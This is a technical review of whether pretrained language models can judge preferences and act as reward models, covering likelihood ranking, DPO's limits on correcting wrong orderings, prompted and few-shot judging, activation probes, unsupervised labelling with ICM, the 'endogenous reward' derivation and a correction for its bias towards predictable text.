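A pretrained model's preference accuracy depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B to compare the responses in preference pairs, and it scored about 50%, which is chance. After fine-tuning only on its own labels, it scored 68%. Much of the information was already in the model, but asking it directly did not elicit it.

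The 2024 hypothesis that pretrained models are poor reward models needs testing in several ways. Researchers have measured how well a model judges preferences using its probabilities, its answers to questions about the responses, and its internal activations. Even an excellent judge would score well below 100% on most preference datasets, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better.

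### Ranking by likelihood

Likelihood ranking needs no prompt beyond the original one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy for more than a dozen open models on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. The table shows two pretrained models, each followed by its instruction-tuned version. The left figure in each cell uses the total log-probability of a response, and the right uses the average per token.

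| Model | HH-RLHF | Stanford Human Preferences | AlpacaFarm | Synthetic GPT-J pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 46.5 / 51.9 | 24.2 / 43.0 | 40.4 / 53.6 | 76.9 / 93.1 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 46.7 / 52.5 | 24.2 / 44.1 | 39.1 / 55.6 | 76.5 / 56.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3 / 52.1 | 23.8 / 44.9 | 42.1 / 53.0 | 77.9 / 93.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.2 / 52.0 | 23.1 / 43.9 | 40.2 / 53.4 | 75.4 / 94.5 |

On HH-RLHF, all seven pretrained models in the study scored between 45.5% and 46.5% using total log-probability, slightly worse than chance. GPT-2, released in 2019, scored 46.0%, about the same as Gemma-7B. Models of such different quality would be unlikely to score so similarly if the score reflected how well they understood the responses.

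The likely reason is length, which doesn't depend on the model doing the scoring. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose a rejected response has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and a chosen response has 60 tokens with an average of −0.8. The chosen response is more predictable per token, but its total is −48, compared with −40 for the rejected response, so ranking by likelihood puts the chosen response second.

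Length probably also explains the scores of around 24% on Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments. Always picking the less probable comment would be right about 76% of the time, so the probabilities do contain information about which comment people preferred, though much of it may only reflect the number of tokens.

Averaging per token removes most of this effect, but pretrained models still judge preferences poorly. Their scores rise to between 50% and 53% on HH-RLHF and between 50% and 54% on AlpacaFarm, where several people rated each pair. On Stanford Human Preferences, the seven models score between 41% and 45% on the test examples but between 56% and 58% on the training examples, so whether they score above or below chance depends on the sample. Chen and colleagues also point out a practical drawback of averaging. Models generate text according to their ordinary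 probabilities, and there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised ones.

UltraFeedback is a harder test because the model has to put four responses in exactly the right order. Random guessing would get the order right one time in 24, or 4.2%. The pretrained models got it right between 2.1% and 2.7% of the time using per-token scores, and less often using total scores.

The synthetic pairs are the exception, with even GPT-2 scoring 81.5% on them by per-token likelihood and the other pretrained models scoring between 88% and 94%. Language models wrote both responses in each pair, and the worse response may be bad enough that its text is less predictable. Likelihood would then detect a bad response, but not the finer differences that people mark in HH-RLHF. It could also be detecting style, since an unusual phrase lowers the probability of a good answer as much as that of a bad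 one.

Instruction tuning hardly changes these results. The only large difference in the table is on the synthetic pairs, where Gemma-7B-IT scores well below its pretrained version. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses, which did not significantly raise their accuracy. This makes sense because such training contains no information about which responses are worse. The 2024 study found that pretrained and instruction-tuned models did not do similarly well under DPO, so good likelihood ranking does not seem to be what makes a model suitable for it.

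These results concern the total and the average of the token log-probabilities. The endogenous reward, covered in the next section, is calculated from the same next-token scores in a different way.

### How a wrong starting order limits DPO

The implicit reward starts at zero, but the model's starting probabilities still affect what DPO can achieve. If the model initially gives the rejected response more probability, DPO can lower its loss a great deal without reversing that order.

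Let $g$ be the size of the reference model's error on a pair:

$$g = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of 5 nats means that the rejected response is about 148 times as probable as the chosen one. Let $h$ be the trained model's lead for the chosen response, $h = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The DPO loss for a single pair then takes a short form:

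$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (h + g)\big)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when $h$ is at least zero. The quantity that $\sigma$ acts on is then at least $\beta g$. Since $-\log\sigma$ falls as that quantity grows, the order is correct exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta g)$$

The next table gives this threshold for $\beta = 0.1$, along with the weight $\sigma(-\beta g)$ that DPO's gradient still puts on the pair at the moment of reversal.

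| Gap $g$ in nats | Loss needed to reverse the order | Weight left on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. A moderate fall is enough for a gap of 5 nats, but a gap of 50 requires the loss to fall by 99%, and by then the pair has almost no influence on the updates. Long responses easily produce gaps this large, since a difference of half a nat per token adds up to 50 nats over 100 tokens.

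In the earlier example, the chosen response moves from −40 to −38 and the rejected one from −35 to −37. The rejected response starts 5 nats ahead, and it is still 1 nat ahead after the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513.

A larger $\beta$ makes this worse because the weight shrinks sooner, while the model still has to shift the log-odds by the same $g$ nats. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 20 nats, less than a ten-thousandth of the weight would remain at the point of reversal.

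Chen and colleagues also work out what perfect training would achieve. If a proportion $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 75% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, enough to overcome a gap of 11 nats. Overcoming a gap of 50 nats would take 99.3% agreement. Even ideal training can therefore leave a wrong order in place, since the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs a moderate preference.

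The limit is stricter for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that trains the model to exceed the reference model's log-ratio by a fixed margin, $1/(2\tau)$. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this margin, the trained model will still rank the pair wrongly at zero loss. With $\tau = 0.1$, the margin is only 5 nats.

DPO corrects few of a model's initial ranking errors. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with SFT before DPO. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the margin widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. The pairs that were hard to correct were considerably longer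 than the easy ones.

DPO can evidently improve a model's answers without correcting its ranking of every pair. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 500 of Pythia-2.8B's responses with a baseline at successive points in training. Early on, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Trying to correct every pair may therefore make the answers worse.

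The threshold could still help explain why pretrained models respond differently to DPO. Preference accuracy counts the wrongly ordered pairs but doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so a pretrained model could have the same accuracy as an instruction-tuned one but much larger gaps, for instance because the chat format is unfamiliar to it.

### Asking the model whether a response is good

Prompted judgement avoids the problem of length, at least in its obvious form, because the score comes from a single token. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Here IPO stands for "implicit preference optimisation" and is unrelated to the identity preference optimisation described above.

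The model received one response at a time, with an instruction suited to the category, such as checking whether the code is correct. Each response's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a faulty one scored 0.35, which counts as a success because the correct program scored higher.

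The test pairs came from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark with 23 subsets. Garg and colleagues give scores for each subset, and the averages below weight the subsets equally. Each cell shows the pretrained model's score, then the instruction-tuned version's. The mathematics subset has no separate column but counts towards the last column.

| Model | Chat | Code | Safety | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
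| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7 → 64.4 | 50.5 → 52.8 | 59.5 → 80.5 | 53.3 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 → 62.1 | 61.6 → 67.2 | 52.2 → 80.2 | 57.2 → 68.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.5 → 59.6 | 54.4 → 73.9 | 62.5 → 87.9 | 56.7 → 69.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 → 61.3 | 68.7 → 70.9 | 54.6 → 83.9 | 57.5 → 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.2 → 60.9 | 81.3 → 80.6 | 59.3 → 86.1 | 59.2 → 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 → 78.3 | 85.8 → 83.1 | 85.1 → 93.2 | 72.9 → 81.8 |

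By this measure, pretrained models are worse judges than their instruction-tuned versions, which all score 9 to 13 points higher overall. Skywork 8B, a dedicated reward model, averages 85.0% on the same subsets, only 3 points above the best instruction-tuned model and 12 above the best pretrained one.

The advantage varies by category, however. On code, both pretrained Qwen models did slightly better than their instruction-tuned versions, and pretrained Mistral-7B was only 2 points behind its tuned version. The largest gains are in safety, where the gap for Mistral-7B is 29 points. At first sight, this fits the 2024 study, in which DPO badly worsened the pretrained model's toxicity score.

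The safety scores are the least convincing part of the comparison. Garg and colleagues' safety prompts describe the response as a refusal and then ask whether the refusal is appropriate. When only one of the two responses is a refusal, a model can score well by identifying which one fits the description, and instruction-tuned models may simply be better at reading the prompt.

The choice of prompts also favoured instruction-tuned models. Garg and colleagues had GPT write several candidate prompts for each category, tested them with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 50 examples from RewardBench, the same benchmark they used for evaluation, and kept the most accurate. They did not select separate prompts for the pretrained models.

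Some pretrained models scored far below the roughly 50% expected from a model that knew nothing. Mistral-7B scored 20% on the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 23% on refusals of offensive requests, where its instruction-tuned version scored 94%. A score of 20% means that "Yes" was more probable after the worse response in about 80% of pairs, so the model must have been picking up something about the responses that the question did not ask for. Scores on the mathematics subset also vary widely, from 23% for Llama-3.2-1B to 98% for Llama-3.2-3B, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability.

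On RM-Bench, a second benchmark that tests for subtle errors and for the influence of style, most of the differences disappear. The pretrained models averaged between 49% and 55% on code, and the instruction-tuned ones between 51% and 57%. Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 86% on RewardBench's code pairs, scored only 55%. Its RewardBench score probably depended heavily on errors that are easy to spot.

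The form of the answer also matters. An older way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it for a mark out of five. Garg and colleagues found that this worked very badly on pretrained models, so they tested it only on instruction-tuned ones, where it produced many ties and scored far worse. Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 17% across four categories with marks out of five and 78% with the probability of "Yes", so a low score from one form of question is weak evidence of what a model can distinguish.

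Judgements of this quality can be good enough to train on, at least after some instruction tuning. Garg and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, scored them by the answering model's own probability of "Yes", and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for DPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.4, slightly higher than with labels from the Skywork reward model. The average for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT rose from 7.8 to 13.2, almost entirely because of one school science test. They ran each experiment once and did not test a model without SFT.

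### Prompts that help a pretrained model answer

A pretrained model may need help to treat a question as something to answer. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic developed a long prompt that makes a pretrained model continue a conversation as a helpful assistant would. Bai and colleagues used AI judgements on a larger scale in Constitutional AI (2022). In this method, a language model guided by written principles supplies feedback that would otherwise come from people.

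The assistant prompt alone is not enough to make a pretrained model judge answers well. Wen and colleagues optimised the prompt, and Llama 3.1 still scored 50% at judging preference pairs. With the same kind of prompt, pretrained Llama models scored about 60% at judging whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true and 48% at judging whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct.

Another option is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models two example judgements, then a prompt with two responses and an instruction to output "A" or "B". They read off the probabilities of the two letters, then repeated the question with the responses swapped and averaged the results, because models tend to choose a response partly by its position.

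One study measured judges' bias towards their own responses rather than their accuracy. Each test paired a response from the judge with one from a different model, and a panel of three strong models gave the reference verdicts. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B chose its own response 25.6 percentage points more often than the panel did, while the difference for the instruction-tuned version was 0.2 points. Size also helped, as the pretrained 70B model showed a difference of only 0.4 points against the 8B model.

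Some of this self-preference is a response to style. When another model rewrote all the answers in the same attractive style, the bias of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The panel that gave the reference verdicts agreed with human judges on only 74 of 100 pairs, but its errors cannot explain such a large difference between two versions of one model.

Self-preference would distort a model's judgments most when it compares its own answers with answers from other sources. It matters less when both answers come from the same model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for example, compared its own GSM8K solutions and still ranked them slightly worse than chance.

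### Reading judgements from activations

Training a linear layer on a model's internal representations, or activations, requires labelled pairs, but contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, works without labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that is logically consistent, so that if "A is better than B" counts as true, "B is better than A" counts as false.

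Wen and colleagues tried CCS on pretrained Llama models. It reached 67% accuracy on GSM8K solutions and 63% on TruthfulQA, but only 53% on preference pairs. Even 53% is a high estimate, because they report the best layer and the better of the two possible directions.

A near-chance result from CCS doesn't show that the activations lack information about which response is better. CCS searches for a direction that is consistent across opposite statements, and many features besides quality meet that requirement. For example, "A is longer than B" and "B is longer than A" cannot both be true, so the direction might track length or another feature unrelated to quality. CCS cannot select the feature the researcher wants.

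### Producing preference labels without people

Wen and colleagues' own method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), requires labels to be predictable from one another as well as logically consistent. It turns each preference pair into a claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and the model labels the claim true or false.

Suppose that one claim calls honesty more harmless than lying, and another calls writing correct code more harmless than cheating on a test of the code. A model that sees the label "true" on the first claim will find "true" more probable on the second, because both follow from one familiar idea of harmlessness. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

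$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt includes all the others as examples. $I(D)$ counts the contradictions, and $\alpha$ (here a weighting, not a share of people) balances the two terms. Without the second term, labelling every claim "true" would score well, and on preference pairs the search almost always ended with that labelling.

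Finding the best set of labels takes too much computation, so ICM searches for a good one. It starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. Each time, it resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, though less often as the search goes on. Each example takes two to four steps on average, and the model's weights do not change during the search.

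The model then learns from the labels through fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on new examples for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, or the 8-billion version for GSM8K. The human-labelled row uses correct benchmark labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and ordinary crowdsourced labels for the preference pairs.

| Source of the training labels | Preference pairs | TruthfulQA | GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
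| Human or benchmark labels | 65.5 | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.2 | 81.9 | 75.1 |
| The pretrained model, through ICM | 68.0 | 90.9 | 77.0 |

The preference dataset had 2,048 training examples and 933 test examples. ICM's advantage over human labels is small, and the comparison is a little unfair to people because each human training label came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes of four. ICM did better than noisy human labels, which are not the best labels people could provide.

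Even so, 68% is well above the 50% that the same model scored when prompted. Fine-tuning trained the model to apply a judgement consistently, but no person or other model told it which responses were better. Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels worked better as examples in a prompt than artificially corrupted labels of equal accuracy. They suspect that ICM's errors fit how the model already represents the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from.

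ICM works only for ideas that the model already associates with the question. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM would have the same difficulty with a dataset that used an unusual standard of quality. The benchmarks may also have been in the model's pretraining data. Plain prompting scored near chance, which is evidence against simple memorisation but doesn't rule it out.

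How well the method works also depends on the quality of pretraining. On TruthfulQA, it almost matched training on correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter model, but fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter model. The models in the 2024 study had seven billion parameters and came from older families, so the results for Llama 3.1 70B do not show that LLaMA-1 or Mistral-7b could judge equally well.

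Wen and colleagues also applied a version of ICM to the pretrained form of Claude 4 Sonnet, a much more capable model. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM scored about 79% on RewardBench. One trained on the same number of professional human labels scored higher on average, especially on difficult chat and mathematics pairs. They then trained an assistant with each reward model, and the two assistants performed about equally well overall. The ICM-based assistant was better at chat and safety, while the one based on human labels was better at mathematics and code.

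*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. It treats ICM, debate between models and some other methods as ways of making a model's behaviour jointly more probable under the pretrained model. A labelling that is coherent in this sense has a short description given the pretrained model, and simple descriptions tend to generalise better than ones that fit a few labels exactly. The argument supports using the pretrained model as a starting assumption about which judgements belong together. It does not guarantee that people share those judgements, and the paper describes the full training process as semi-supervised.

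### Preferences that instruction-tuned models also judge poorly

Low accuracy on a preference dataset does not always mean that a model lacks instruction tuning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested 14 prompted chat and reasoning models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Annotators had scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers removed pairs with factual errors, bad grammar or large differences in length, so the models could not use these common clues to judge which text was preferred.

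The prompted models averaged 53.9%, which is close to what small pretrained models manage on RewardBench. Explicit reward models did only slightly better, at about 58%. Among these, four ordinary classifiers averaged 52.7%, while three models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict averaged about 65%. The best of the three reached 81.8% on the English pairs, a figure that the paper's abstract presents as if it applied to the whole group. (Two of the classifiers have almost identical scores in every English genre, which may be a copying error, so the averages for reward models are approximate.)

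Reasoning did not reliably help the prompted models, and their failure cannot come from the unfamiliar format that makes the task harder for pretrained models. Some human preferences are therefore hard for capable models to predict even when the models interpret the question correctly.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found something similar for long answers to factual and explanatory questions. They collected 1.3 million human preferences and scored answers on nine qualities, such as completeness, coherence and grammar. A simple linear model using only these scores predicted human choices about as well as leading closed-source language models. The language models were also sensitive to the order and length of the answers. Most of the labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but scored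 higher. These votes also reflect timing and popularity, so part of the language models' disagreement with the labels is not an error of judgement.

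## Does next-token prediction already contain a reward function?

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that any language model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward and compute it from the language model's next-token scores, without preference data or further training. If they are right, pretrained models are better reward models than the 2024 hypothesis allows. The derivation is sound, but the reward for a complete response is the response's likelihood plus a constant. Likelihood ranks human preferences poorly.

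### Treating text as expert behaviour

The argument comes from reinforcement learning, so it treats writing as a series of decisions. The text so far is the state $s$, the next token is the action $a$, and adding the token produces the next state $s'$. A Q-function gives each action a score that combines its immediate reward with the reward that can still follow. In the "soft" version of the theory, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so it usually takes good actions but not always the best one. The soft value of a state combines the scores of all its actions:

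$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

This is a smoothed maximum. Two actions with scores of 2 and 0 give a value of 2.13, and two actions that both score 2 give 2.69. (The general formula includes a temperature, which is 1 here.)

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Li and colleagues use a method called inverse soft Q-learning, which looks for the Q-function that maximises

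$$\sum_{(s,a)} \Big( Q(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} \Big)$$

over all the decisions in the expert's record. If that record is the training text, the problem is already familiar. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the same exponential rule. With logits in place of $Q$, the expression in brackets is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the sum is the log-likelihood that next-token training maximises. The logits of a fully trained model are therefore a solution to the inverse problem.

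A token's Q-value includes future reward. The inverse soft Bellman operator removes this by subtracting the value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

The second form of a single token's endogenous reward follows because the token's log-probability is its logit minus the value of the state.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already drawn a connection between imitation and reward learning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which rewrote inverse soft Q-learning as ordinary likelihood training with an added regularisation term.

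### The reward for a whole response

Adding up the token rewards makes most of the formula disappear. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these values cancel. No reward can follow the last token, so Li and colleagues take the final value as zero. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, this leaves

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Here is an example with a response of two tokens.

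| Token | Logit | Value before | Value after | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | | | | −1.5 | 4.5 |

The total reward of 4.5 is the log-probability of −1.5 plus the prompt's value of 6. Every other response to the prompt also has 6 added to its log-probability, so the endogenous reward ranks complete responses the same way total log-probability does. For pretrained models, both have the same accuracy on the HH-RLHF preference data, at or slightly below chance.

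Next-token training does not determine how the reward divides among individual tokens. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit in the second state would change neither the model's behaviour nor its training loss. The value of that state would rise from 4 to 14, the first token's reward would fall to −9, and the second's would rise to 13.5, but the total would still be 4.5. A similar theorem about SFT in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) allows for this by equating logits with a Q-function only up to a term that depends on the state.

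Token rewards may still be useful in practice. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) recovers them from an SFT model by measuring them against a baseline. Models trained with reinforcement learning on these rewards consistently did better than the SFT models in instruction-following tests.

The formula also shows that DPO's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in endogenous reward since training began, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO's implicit reward therefore leaves out the endogenous reward the starting model already had.

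The starting model's endogenous reward still affects the result through the KL penalty. Maximising a learned reward $r$ with that penalty is the same as maximising $r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with a bonus for varied output, so the reference model's likelihood acts as a second reward. If a pretrained model gives good answers a very low probability, this second reward penalises them. Raghavendra and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor results of preference training without SFT.

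### What the proof assumes

The theory treats the training text as written by an expert whose choices are soft-optimal for some true reward. This is a reasonable approximation for SFT on carefully chosen answers, but pretraining text comes from a huge number of writers with different aims, including people who are mistaken or trying to deceive. A reward that explains all their behaviour need not be a reward for helpfulness or honesty. If a false belief is more common in the text than its correction, a model that has learned the text well may give the false statement the higher reward.

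Li and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward could amplify a model's biases, and they suggest adding occasional feedback from people or from a system of rules.

The accuracy guarantee is also weak for long responses. Suppose the model's log-probability for any token in any context differs from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$. For two responses of $T$ tokens each, the theorem limits the error in the predicted preference probability to $T\varepsilon/2$. With 200 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 1, which is uninformative because the error in a probability can never exceed 1.

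Another theorem bounds how far a model can fall short of the expert. The bound grows with the square of the response length under imitation, but only linearly after reinforcement learning on the model's own endogenous reward. Because these are upper bounds, comparing them does not prove that reinforcement learning will improve a particular model.

### How well the endogenous reward performed

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, the benchmark of subtle errors and style. They compared it with explicit reward models and with prompted judgement by the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows preference accuracy in per cent.

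| Scoring method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Prompted, probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Prompted, comparison of two responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |

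The endogenous reward did about as well overall as the two explicit reward models. It was strong on chat, but the Skywork model did better in the other three categories. The overall lead of 0.1 points over Skywork is too small to matter, especially since the endogenous reward's four category scores average 71.5, not the 70.2 in the table. On the benchmark's hard pairs, it scored 49.4%, below every prompted method.

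These results do not show that a pretrained model contains a good reward function, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned. If its tuning included preference training, as instruction tuning often does, some of its judgement came from preference data.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues also departed from the derivation's plain sum by giving later tokens less weight, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence what follows. On RM-Bench, each token counted for 93% as much as the one before it, down to a minimum weight of 3%, reached at about the 50th token. In the other experiments the figure was 95%, with no minimum, so the first 14 tokens carried about half of the total weight.

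With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score no longer ranks responses by likelihood. The weighting also reduces the penalty that total log-probability places on long responses. This may be why the endogenous reward did so much better on chat than likelihood ranking usually does, but Li and colleagues report no result without the weighting.

Another experiment tested whether instructions could change the reward. It used a dataset with separate preferences for four professional domains and put a description of one domain in the prompt before scoring. The academic prompt gave 76.9% accuracy on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment. The entertainment prompt gave 72.1% on entertainment and 30.4% on academic preferences. The reward should change in this way because it is built from the model's probabilities, which depend on the instructions in the prompt.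 On another benchmark, with many user-specific preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, slightly above the 56.9% from asking the model to compare the responses.

Only one experiment used a model that was not instruction-tuned, and it tested training rather than judging. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using the model's own endogenous reward. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8. In their sample answer from before training, the model drifts into Python code and invented output. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier answers rather than better reasoning, and they did not run a comparison with a random reward to separate the two.

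### Why rewarding likely text favours trivial text

A model rewarded for likely text can raise its score by becoming more predictable. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove this for a single token in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. If the reward is the token's log-probability under a fixed model, the expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for all possible tokens. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the best policy always writes the most likely token. Wang, Hou and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety and content triviality bias.

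A KL penalty only limits the effect. When the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 60% and 40%. The more likely one rises to 69% with $\beta = 1$ and to 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Under the soft theory, the original model is already optimal for its endogenous reward, so a bonus for varied output as large as the theory assumes would prevent this shift but also prevent any improvement.

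Making a model's output more predictable can help when its most likely answer is also correct. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the same reward, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and calls the process sharpening. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always find the most likely complete response, so a model may be able to give a better answer than it normally does. The paper reports that favouring likely complete responses improved results on a range of reasoning tasks. This fits the gains in mathematics, where many samples may agree on one correct answer. Good writing has no single correct answer, and predictable sentences are often dull.

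Wang and colleagues had a panel of three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 pieces of writing. These sentences had an average likelihood reward of −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 average for ordinary ones. Using the likelihood reward to select the same number of sentences from each text as the panel did recovered only 20.7% of the panel's choices.

Their correction compares two versions of a model. The generalist, $\pi_b$, is the model before SFT on good examples of the task, and the specialist, $\pi_s$, is the model afterwards. The corrected reward for a token is

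$$r = \log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

where $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$ in the main experiments. The log-ratio is positive for tokens that SFT made more likely. The factor $(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}$ shrinks the correction for tokens that the specialist would almost certainly write anyway. Here are four possible tokens.

| Generalist's probability | Specialist's probability | Likelihood reward | Corrected reward |
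|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −7.85 |

In the top row, the safe token has the highest likelihood, but after the correction, the token that SFT made six times as likely has the highest reward. The corrected reward averaged −0.80 on the sentences the panel chose as best and −0.93 on ordinary ones, and it identified 35.8% of the panel's choices.

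Wang and colleagues then used both rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on writing. They used half of a 20,000-sample writing dataset for SFT and the other half for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and each response's reward was its average reward per token. They added the dataset's sample text to each group of eight, which raised the standard the model's responses had to beat. The last column of the table shows the unweighted average of nine writing scores.

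| Training | LongBench-Write | Literature and arts | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 54.0 | 63.2 |
| SFT | 83.1 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SFT, then likelihood reward | 84.5 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| SFT, then corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then the correction term alone | 76.2 | 60.1 | 68.3 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. The likelihood reward added about 2 points to the average, so it was useful despite triviality bias. The correction added a little under 2 more. Using the correction term alone was worse than using no reinforcement learning, which suggests that the likelihood term keeps the text coherent.

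In mathematics, a Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 44.1 after SFT, 48.9 with the likelihood reward and 50.2 with the corrected reward. Across the tasks, the model's output still became less varied during training with the corrected reward, but more slowly. Language models gave all the writing scores, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of prose those models rate highly.

Wang and colleagues' argument that the correction always favours varied text is less secure than the experiments, because their proof replaces the log-ratio with its absolute value. The correction can also lower the reward for an unlikely token, as the bottom row of the token table shows.

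The correction brings the endogenous reward closer to DPO's implicit reward. The log-ratio between the specialist and the generalist is the specialist's implicit reward, with the generalist as the reference and $\beta = 1$. The extra information comes from the good examples used for SFT, since a single pretrained model has no second model's log-probabilities to subtract. Wang and colleagues don't need preference labels, but they still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as good writing.

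### The values that reward models inherit

The probabilities a pretrained model assigns to text can also affect an explicit reward model, because the reward model usually starts as a language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary (about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3) as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models overvalued frequent tokens, so training on preferences does not remove every bias towards common text.

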